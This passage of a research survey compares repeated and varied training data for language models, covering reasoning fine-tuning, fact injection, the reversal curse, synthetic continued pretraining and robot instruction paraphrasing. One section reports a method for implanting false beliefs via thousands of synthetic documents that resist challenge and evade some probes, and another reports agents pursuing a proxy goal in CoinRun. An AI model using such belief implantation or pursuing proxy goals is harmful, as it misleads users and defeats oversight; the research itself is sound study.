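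Developers need not avoid all repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which about four passes over a whole corpus did almost no harm. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the OLMo 3 developers limit repetition of a domain to between four and seven passes, and the Phi-4 developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

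### Repeating a few worked solutions

In one kind of fine-tuning, far more repetition than this has worked well. Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on worked solutions that run to thousands of tokens. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how many of the examples were unique. They then tested the models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions:

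| Unique examples | Passes | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly | Olmo3-7B test accuracy | Qwen3-4B test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 100% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 100% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Every row has the same number of exposures, so the comparison is fair, and it clearly favours repetition, even though Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass. Models stopped improving once they had memorized their training examples, and further passes erased most of the smaller Qwen model's gain.

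Repetition helps partly because it teaches models to finish their answers. After one pass, Olmo models finished only 24% of their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. A model that never finishes can't give an answer, however well it reasons. Every training example ends with a conclusion, so 400 examples can teach a model to reach one as well as 51,200 can, provided the model sees them often enough.

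Kopiczko and colleagues suspect that this training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, though they leave the cause open. That would help explain why models trained on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as those trained on correct ones. On the science questions, they scored 29.3% after 16 passes, compared with 23.4% for models trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, and they still contained long reasoning.

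Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar advantage for repetition with a 14-billion-weight model. They compared eight passes over about 2,500 mathematics examples with one pass over about 20,000, each with 640 updates of the same size. The model trained on repeated examples scored 61.7% on competition mathematics, against 48.0% for the single pass. It also scored higher on code (51.7% against 45.4%) and science (59.9% against 46.8%), although all the training examples were about mathematics.

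Eight passes over all 20,000 examples did better still, with scores of 66.0%, 51.7% rising to 55.1%, and 63.3% on the same three tests. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that more varied data still adds value. But to fit eight passes into 640 updates, they made each batch eight times larger, so the model also processed eight times as many examples. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the new problems.

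They also found that short runs can give misleading results. On several tests outside mathematics, performance fell early in training, then recovered and eventually exceeded the original model's. Answers became very long during the dip and shorter as performance recovered. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when they combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

### What a later round of training reveals

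All of those tests came immediately after the training on worked solutions, but developers often train a model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether a model keeps reasoning after further training. The base model could already solve about 95% of the test problems when made to reason first, so Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems. This mostly taught it to reason before answering, which it had previously done in only 39% of its answers.

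There were three versions of the training, each with 4,480 exposures. One used 579 solutions about eight times each. Another used 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each. The third returned to the 579 problems about eight times but supplied a different correct solution on each visit. Sheikh then trained each model further on data that did not teach mathematics, and tested it while forcing it to reason first:

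| | Same solutions repeated | New problem each time | Same problems, new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| After one pass over everyday instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| After a harsher test on those instructions | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| After a harsher test on puzzles with bare answers | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The models in the third column saw as few problems as those in the first, so a shortage of problems can't explain the losses. The cause was repeating the exact text. Varying the solution was enough to prevent the losses, even without varying the problem.

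The direction of the result was the same in repeat runs, with a larger model, with a model from another family and on an arithmetic game, but its size varied widely. In the harsher instruction test, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across sets of repeated problems, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted how large it would be. Stopping after about three passes prevented most of the damage in the main model, but not always in the others.

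Sheikh attributes this result to the training method, which used a LoRA adapter. The adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. The larger the values in those two matrices, the further each update moves the combined weights. Repetition made the values larger, so later training moved the combined weights about 1.6 times as far as in the model that saw each solution once.

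Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss from everyday instructions, as expected on this account. It did not fully protect the model in the harsher instruction test, where the repeated solutions still lowered the score by 9.4 points more. So larger updates can't fully explain the loss, though this last result comes from one run.

The reasoning ability was still there. Five updates on worked solutions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, worked about as well. Further training had suppressed the habit of reasoning, which training on repeated text had left easy to disrupt.

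A model can also lose other abilities during the repetition. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on four business tasks with 5,000 examples each. Scores on the tasks held steady or rose through eight passes, but the models' ability to follow general instructions often declined. In the steepest decline, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight.

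Their results conflict less than they seem to with those of Kopiczko and colleagues. In every comparison, new examples lowered validation loss, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out examples word for word, more than repeated ones did. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with repetition, but their models solved more problems anyway. The drop in instruction-following is still a real drawback, though part of it may come from keeping the learning rate high for too long. In a single run, letting the rate decrease over the same eight passes left accuracy at 39% instead of 15%.

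### Variety that lowers quality or changes the target

New examples help only if the model learns the right thing from them. When Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-weight model on low-quality mathematics solutions, its accuracy on code fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and it also got worse at mathematics. Training it instead on long solutions to a single arithmetic game raised its accuracy on code to 43.8%.

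Training on the arithmetic game led to better results on four of the five reasoning tests than training on varied mathematics problems with the reasoning removed. The game's examples were narrow in subject, but they showed the model trying an approach, checking it and going back. For this kind of training, demonstrating a useful procedure seems to matter more than covering many subjects.

More variety can also make training data less like the examples the model will later encounter. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, had a language model write training examples for answering questions about long texts and for completing stories. For the stories, they controlled variety by changing the number of topics. When models trained only on this generated data, more variety improved their predictions on real examples, but none matched models trained on real data.

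The result changed when the researchers mixed generated and real examples. Moderately varied generated examples helped when real ones were scarce, but highly varied ones did harm. In the story task, the most varied generated data was also the least similar to the real stories by the researchers' measure, so the harm may have come from variety itself or from extra topics that had little to do with the test.

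### When to add contexts and when to repeat

Whether repetition works as well as variation depends a lot on whether the model already has the ability. Sheikh also trained a model on a task it could hardly do, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. Before training, the model solved 0.2% of the problems. It solved 66.3% after training that showed it each solution once, but only 37.9% after training that repeated a few solutions. Training on new solutions to the same problems gave a result in between.

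Repetition therefore looks best for habits such as reasoning first or finishing an answer, where the model already has the underlying ability and every example shows the same behaviour. For a new procedure, varied examples show which steps depend on the particular numbers. This evidence comes from a single artificial task, and it complicates the advice to vary solutions, because the model trained on new solutions to old problems lost the most in a mild later round of training.

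The value of new contexts also depends on how long the model has trained. Early on, it may not have fitted its examples yet, and moderate variety or another pass can be the fastest way to improve. Once it has memorized them, more passes help little and may cause overfitting, so new contexts become more valuable. Mixing in a lot of unrelated text can delay that point without new versions of the examples.

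Repeating training examples does not replace varying them when the test changes something that stayed fixed in training. In experiments by Behnia and colleagues, the models with the least varied training data were trained on each fact about 19,000 times. When positions differed between templates, these models still could not recall the facts in a new template.

If more training will follow, a developer has reason to prefer new text even when repetition scores as well or better now. Replacing about 6% of the later training data with the original solutions is a precaution that takes fewer resources. In Sheikh's experiments, it prevented the loss in a gentle later round of training and reduced it by 46% and 89% in the two harsh tests.

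Repetition's best results are the hardest to judge. Kopiczko and colleagues got their highest scores from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained for 16 to 32 passes, whereas Sheikh's models became fragile after about eight passes. Sheikh trained only adapters, and nobody has yet tested whether reasoning learned from repeated solutions by full fine-tuning is as easy to disrupt.

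## Adding new facts to a model that is already trained

Developers often want a trained model to know something discovered or announced after its training ended. Such a model can already recall facts and answer questions, which the small models trained from scratch on biographies had to learn, so varied examples might help it less. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, including the one about Zorvathine. They added the facts one at a time, so each new fact went into weights that the earlier facts had already changed.

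### Stating a fact and using it

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model for 24 steps on each fact, with one example per step. Repeated training used a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios in which the fact had a consequence, and contrasts with ordinary knowledge. The researchers usually trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact, then merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact.

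They tested each fact with five types of question, which a language model had written separately from the training examples:

| Type | What a question about Zorvathine might ask | What a strictly correct answer has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How the metal changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn a solid piece into liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
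| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen | No, the vessel would melt |
| Counterfactual | How it differs from ordinary metals when cooled | It melts |

Before training, the 4-billion-weight model got 4% of the questions right under lenient grading, which accepts an answer that merely states the relevant fact. With the fact in its prompt, it got 91% right.

To test whether models could use a fact, not just state it, O'Neill and colleagues subtracted strict accuracy from lenient accuracy. After repeated training, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so models often stated the fact without answering the question. After varied training, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. The pattern held for both model sizes, and for the smaller model when the researchers trained all its weights instead of an adapter. Varied training also led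 to higher strict accuracy on the three harder types of question, so the gap did not narrow simply because models had failed to learn the fact.

The difference does not come from too little training or from varied examples that gave away the answers. Extending repeated training to 192 steps kept recall and paraphrase accuracy high but did not consistently improve results on the other questions. When the 24 varied prompts only asked for the fact or restated it, the gap after 192 steps was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 points for repeated training.

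Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on showing the model how to apply the fact. A likely reason is that a model trained on one sentence can do well by producing that sentence whenever Zorvathine comes up. This doesn't work when 24 prompts each have a different reply, so the model has to take account of the rest of the prompt.

### After twenty facts

O'Neill and colleagues then taught models twenty facts in sequence and returned to the first nineteen. These scores use strict grading and leave out the counterfactual questions:

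| How the model learned every fact | Accuracy on the first nineteen |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Imitating answers written in advance | 13% |
| Imitation while writing its own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the version |
| Varied examples | 46% |

The middle two rows are forms of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Both used the same 24 varied prompts as the last row but not its prepared answers, so varied prompts alone don't account for the 46%. With a second set of invented facts, repeated training scored 2.9% and varied training scored 36.8%.

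Even with varied examples, the models failed more than half of the questions about earlier facts. Their average accuracy on a small set of general tests, mostly mathematics and multiple-choice questions, also fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty varied writes. The researchers added a penalty for overlap between the adapters to try to stop them from interfering with one another. This reduced the overlap by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on application and composition questions (46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without).

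Some of the forgotten facts may still have been in the weights. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in half of these cases, the model kept at least 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given the original statement. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact learned later, so the newer facts seem to have intruded on questions about the older ones. The evidence that the older facts remained in the weights is indirect, because it relies on the probability of a single sentence per fact, and nobody showed that the models could recover the answers.

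### Does variety make a memory durable?

Each model learned all twenty facts in the same way, so the difference between 1% and 46% has two possible causes. Varied examples of a fact could make it less likely to be lost in later training, or they could make training on that fact less damaging to the facts learned before it.

To separate these, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one original fact and then ten later ones, choosing repeated or varied training independently for each part. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. Accuracy on the original fact at the end was:

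| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the original fact had no clear effect, with a change of −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1).

This is strong evidence that learning a fact in many contexts does not protect it from later training. Suppose a developer teaches a model about Zorvathine in 24 contexts, and a customer then fine-tunes it on ten other facts, each repeated word for word. The model will probably find the fact about Zorvathine about as hard to use as if the developer had also repeated it word for word. This suggests that the way to preserve old facts is to vary the contexts of the new ones.

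It is also surprising that, when the later facts were taught with varied examples, the model ended up using the original facts equally well whether it had learned them by repetition or from varied examples. A model usually struggles to use a fact straight after learning it by repetition. Training on varied examples of ten other facts may have taught the model how to use the first one, much as varied biographies of celebrities helped small models answer questions about other people. Alternatively, facts learned from varied examples may have started with higher accuracy and lost more of it during the later training. The crossed design can't distinguish these explanations without accuracy scores from before that training.

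Varied examples may preserve old facts only because they change the weights less than a repeated sentence does. An experimenter could test this by lowering the learning rate for the repeated sentences until both kinds of training changed the weights by the same amount. If the difference in retention then disappeared, it would show that smaller updates protect old facts as well as varied examples do.

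The crossed result seems to conflict with Sheikh's finding that a reasoning habit was easier to disrupt when the model had learned it from repeated solutions. But Sheikh's main runs kept training the same adapter, while O'Neill and colleagues merged each adapter into the model and started a new one. Doing this in Sheikh's tests also reduced the loss of the habit. How a model learned something may therefore affect how long it lasts mainly when later training continues with the same adapter.

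### A hundred wordings in one direction

All five Zorvathine questions name the metal. A question that doesn't, such as "Which metal melts when it gets cold?", would be much harder, because the model would have to recall the name from the property. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly models can fail at this.

They invented facts about fictitious celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on short statements of them. For 30 of the facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results on new prompts:

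| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a result of grading, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. But in reverse, models given a description did not even assign a higher probability to the correct name than to a random one. With 100 facts per order and 100 paraphrases of each, a smaller GPT-3 model also scored 0% in reverse.

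In the toy model of accidental cues, the order in which a fact is stated is a cue that appears in every context, so adding paraphrases can't remove it. Berglund and colleagues also trained the models on 30 other facts in both orders, hoping they would learn that such facts are reversible. This didn't help, whereas the varied celebrity biographies did.

Almost all the models scored 100% at reversing a statement when it was in their prompt, so the problem is in how training stores the fact. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but it does not reward the model for producing A after B.

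*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared training methods that do produce correct reversals, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to restore them, and found that success required training the model to predict the first entity. Even then, the network appeared to store the two directions more as separate entries than as one fact it could read either way.

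Training can supply the missing direction in several ways. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both normal and reverse word order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed text, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data instead and raised a 1-billion-weight model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

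On real facts, the asymmetry is usually less extreme, because web text often contains both directions. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Documents that mention both Tom Cruise and his mother are much more often about him than about her.

### Writing the consequences into the training data

If a model doesn't draw a conclusion from the facts it has learned, a developer can add the conclusion to its training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave a model the training data in its prompt, had it write out what could be inferred from the data, and added the results to the data for fine-tuning.

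They used two kinds of prompt. A local prompt contained one sentence, with instructions to reword it and state anything that followed from it. For example, given "trillips are taller than zax", the model should produce "zax are shorter than trillips". A global prompt contained all the training documents, with instructions to state what followed from one of them in light of the rest.

On the celebrity facts from Berglund and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning again scored close to zero when tested in reverse, while fine-tuning on the expanded data scored nearly as high as putting all the facts in the prompt. The expanded data also helped with made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each comparison had already appeared after ten different opening phrases, but these did not change its direction.

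The hardest test used an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. For example, if gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals here, probably because models could also infer the answers from related facts. Adding inferences to the training data improved results on reversals and chained deductions, and also helped with reworded questions about facts stated in training. The global prompt was generally the most useful. But when the training data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, models still struggled to work out other facts about it.

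These gains don't show that fine-tuned models learned to reverse facts or chain them together, because in many cases the model that wrote the training data had already done the reasoning and included the reversed statement. This is useful in practice, but it differs from the benefit in O'Neill and colleagues' control, where restatements alone helped models answer new kinds of question. Restating a fact seems to make it easier to use in the direction the model learned it, but the training data has to state the fact in a new direction before the model can use it that way.

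Where the extra sentences go also matters. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from the expanded data when they split documents so that each sentence became a separate training example. Their explanation is that a model learns little from predicting a restatement of a fact if the same document has already stated it. If so, a model would learn less from 24 rewordings of the Zorvathine sentence in one document than from the same 24 in separate documents.

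### From rewording to new connections

Developers usually want to teach a model a collection of documents, which has too many useful consequences to list by hand. Several methods instead use a language model to generate large amounts of new text from the collection. The methods differ mainly in whether the new text only rewords the documents or does more with them.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced EntiGraph, which works in two steps:

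1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For many pairs and triples of entities, the model writes a new text about how they are related in the document.

A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so the method can prompt for many distinct texts without relying on the model to vary its output on its own.

EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the sources from 39.5% to 56.2%, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Training on the originals slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Training on reworded versions raised it, but so much more slowly than training on EntiGraph's text that Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million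 tokens.

EntiGraph adds no information that isn't already in the books, so Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of why it helps. In the model, training memorizes the links between entities that a text states and infers nothing. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the learner knows both links but not the one from A to C. Each synthetic text picks a random pair of entities, looks for a chain of stated links between them and, if there is one, writes down the missing connections. After *t* texts, the share of all pairs that the learner knows is approximately

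*p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*)

where *p* is the share stated in the original documents and *C* is the further share that can be deduced from them. The sum runs over groups of pairs: μ(*k*) is the fraction of deducible pairs in group *k*, and *a*ₖ is the chance that any one text teaches a pair in that group.

In an invented example, a pair with a 1 in 1,000 chance per text has a 63% chance of being known after 1,000 texts, while a pair with a 1 in 100,000 chance needs about 100,000 texts to reach 63%. Returns diminish because common connections are learned quickly and rare ones slowly. Gains eventually stop, because connections that the documents don't imply never appear. A formula of this shape closely fits the accuracy curve, though a formula with several adjustable parameters would fit many smooth curves.

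Active Reading leaves the choice of method to the model. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model read a document, propose ways to study it, and then apply each one. It might put historical events on a timeline, for example, or explain a concept by analogy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on each kind of text, generating about 4 billion words for each synthetic method:

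| Training text | Questions about Wikipedia articles | Look-up questions about company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, without knowing the test | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the best Active Reading result matched the original model's score when it had the right article in its prompt (65.9%). On the company filings, the original model scored 84.7% with the right document in its prompt, and training fell well short of that. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions levelled off early with paraphrases and later with generated questions, but with Active Reading it was still rising at 4 billion words.

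Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that all the methods soon produced text containing most of the answers, with generated questions covering the most, so missing answers do not explain why paraphrases did worse. They think Active Reading works better because its texts are more diverse, and its texts from the same article did share fewer word sequences with each other than paraphrases did. But its texts also explained and connected the material, and the experiment did not vary diversity separately.

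The advantage also shrank as the collection grew. Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia articles substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions, until the researchers raised the learning rate and mixed in far more ordinary pretraining text. With these changes, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for a Llama model about 50 times its size.

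*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested these methods on the same 265 books and found smaller differences between them. The researchers generated up to 700 million tokens by rewording, EntiGraph and Active Reading. With all three, accuracy levelled off below that of a model that looked up passages from the books. Combining the three types of document barely improved on Active Reading alone, and the researchers conclude that the types are similar.

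Two changes worked better. When half the text was documents and half was questions with explained answers, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, slightly above the look-up system. Questions about the books themselves helped more than questions about unrelated medical records, but even the unrelated questions gave higher accuracy than training on documents alone. The questions therefore taught the model, in part, how to retrieve and use stored information. Mixing questions with biographies has a similar benefit when training from scratch.

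The other change was to tell the generator to focus each document on a particular question. Han and colleagues had noticed that rewording and Active Reading varied the style of the documents but repeated the same topics, while EntiGraph varied only the topics. Using a question for each document made the documents more varied in both wording and meaning, and accuracy rose faster as the amount of text grew.

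These results suggest that varying the style of a text soon stops helping if every version covers the same points in the same way. For example, the paraphrases in Lee and colleagues' experiments added almost nothing with large batches. A model had reworded each paper one paragraph at a time, with instructions to keep its technical terms and section headings, so each fact stayed in the same place and was surrounded by the same other facts.

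### Testing how deeply a model has learned a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tried to replace what a model already knew, which is harder than adding new facts. They used 24 false facts, from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then planned many types of document set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote 40,000 of them, totalling about 20 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

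They compared this with putting the false fact in the prompt and with editing the weights directly, and tested what they call "belief depth" in three ways:

- **Use.** Would the model apply the fact in a task that never mentioned it? If cakes bake at 450 °F, bakeries need different safety rules and probably spend more on maintaining their ovens.
- **Resistance to challenge.** Would it still rely on the fact when told that its training had included something false, or after four rounds of argument with another model?
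- **Internal representation.** Would a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones, using the model's internal activity, treat the implanted fact as true?

Models trained on the documents did well on the first two tests unless the fact was obviously false. Models also used the fact when it was in the prompt, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Letting a smaller model trained on the documents reason for longer made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

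The internal tests gave more mixed results. An ordinary classifier classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter one, trained on a smaller model specifically to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model rejects it, because the classifier may have relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

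Slocum and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of document variety. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts were used to generate them. In the least varied case, the documents were plain paraphrases of a description of the fact. More variety greatly improved performance on tasks where the fact was only indirectly relevant, but it had little effect when they asked the model about the fact directly.

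This matches O'Neill and colleagues' result, where repeated training was enough for the model to recall a fact but not to use it. In both cases, a developer who tested the model only by asking it for the new fact would conclude that variety was unnecessary.

The comparison holds the number of documents constant but not their content. More prompts produce documents about more situations, so the documents probably state more consequences of the false fact. Some may also resemble the test questions. For example, a memo about oven safety would help a model answer a question about safety in bakery kitchens.

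Slocum and colleagues also tested the effects of variety and quality separately. Revising the documents to state the fact more directly and match the description more closely greatly strengthened the effect. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and citing famous institutions rather than invented ones made no difference. Plain explanatory text worked less well than documents of many types, even with the same number of tokens. Synthetic chats worked as well as documents if the model trained on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

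The number of different documents needed to teach a model a fact seems to depend on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues could replace many of their 40,000 documents with repeats of a much smaller set, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and the model learned the more plausible facts just as well. But for one of the obviously false claims, training on 2,000 documents about 20 times each reduced the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%.

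## Varying instructions and environments so that a behaviour does not depend on accidental cues

A model has to retrieve a fact to use it, but to carry out a behaviour it also has to recognise when the behaviour applies. An accidental cue, such as the compliance department's email in the record-keeping example, can become the trigger for the behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test how well agents generalize after training. A program can generate as many levels as an experimenter wants. The character starts on the far left, has to get past obstacles that kill on contact, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin on the far right.

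In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralization", because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

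The training levels vary in layout and obstacles, so the agent can't memorize a route through all of them and has to learn to jump and dodge. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level. Nothing in training, including the varied layouts and obstacles, favours the first rule over the second.

When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

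These tests need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to predict which accidental cue an agent will learn. The coin had always been next to a wall in training. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different cues, neither of which was the coin.

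Training episodes are sometimes too short to include a situation that the agent will meet later. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields offered protection. In games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. When tested in games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Agents trained on games of 100 steps encountered a grid without monsters during training, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on games of 200 steps.

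### How rare the informative levels can be

The 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiments tried no smaller share apart from zero, and give a simple argument for why a small share can fail. Suppose the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels separate the intended goal from the accidental one. An agent that pursues the accidental goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, the accidental goal can survive whenever

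α ≤ ε

For example, if 1% of levels separate the goals, ignoring the right one costs at most 0.01 per level on average, which training may never get round to correcting. (The argument shows only that the wrong goal can survive, not that it will.)

They tested this in three maze games with a mouse. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce. When levels were drawn at random, the mouse learned the intended goal only if about 10% of the levels separated it from the accidental one in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. The toy model of cue elimination is too optimistic here.

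Methods that favour levels with high "regret", the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, reduced the share of training levels that needed to have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on those levels, so the methods select them more often, and nobody has to identify the accidental cue in advance.

In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method was given the true best score for every level, and it worked at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. In the game with keys, it did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts. When no levels separated the goals, selection alone could not help, but a method that also edited levels could succeed by creating some that did.

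### A robot that knows one sentence per task

The accidental cue can be in the wording of an instruction as well as in the scenery, as it is in CoinRun. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Its developers fine-tuned versions of it for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with exactly one instruction per task. The standard test uses those instructions verbatim.

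In the ten tasks that Li and colleagues used most, the instruction specifies which of two black bowls the robot should pick up, such as the one between the plate and the ramekin. The model succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases. Swapping in synonyms lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.

They then trained the model for another 2,000 steps on its original demonstrations. The images and the correct movements stayed the same, but each instruction was now one of 21 rewordings for its task. A control model had the same extra training with the original instructions. Each success rate below comes from 250 attempts:

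| Extra training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Held-out paraphrase | Change with a paraphrase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | −38.0 (−44.8 to −31.2) |
| Original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | −32.0 (−38.8 to −25.2) |
| Varied instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | +2.0 (−4.0 to +8.0) |

Without the control, 2,000 extra training steps could have explained the improvement. Extra training can also narrow the gap by making a model worse on the original instructions, and nearly half of the control's six-point change came from that decline. Since the control had the same demonstrations and number of steps, the rest of the improvement must come from the varied wording. The interval around +2.0 includes zero, so there is no sign of a remaining loss, although a loss of up to 4 points would also fit the data.

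The paraphrases in the main test were among the training rewordings, so the model could have memorized them. The held-out paraphrases were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler words. After varied training, the model did as well on these as on the familiar paraphrases, while the control lost 26.4 points. A second training run gave similar results.

This is good evidence of transfer to new wording, but the same language model wrote both sets of paraphrases, and people may phrase things less predictably. Typos and odd capitalisation, which the training rewordings did not include, still caused a 6.8-point drop. This was the largest remaining drop of any type, though it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

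A model could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the model the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still completed the original task. It did so 2.4% of the time before varied training and 2.8% after, so it was still using the instruction.

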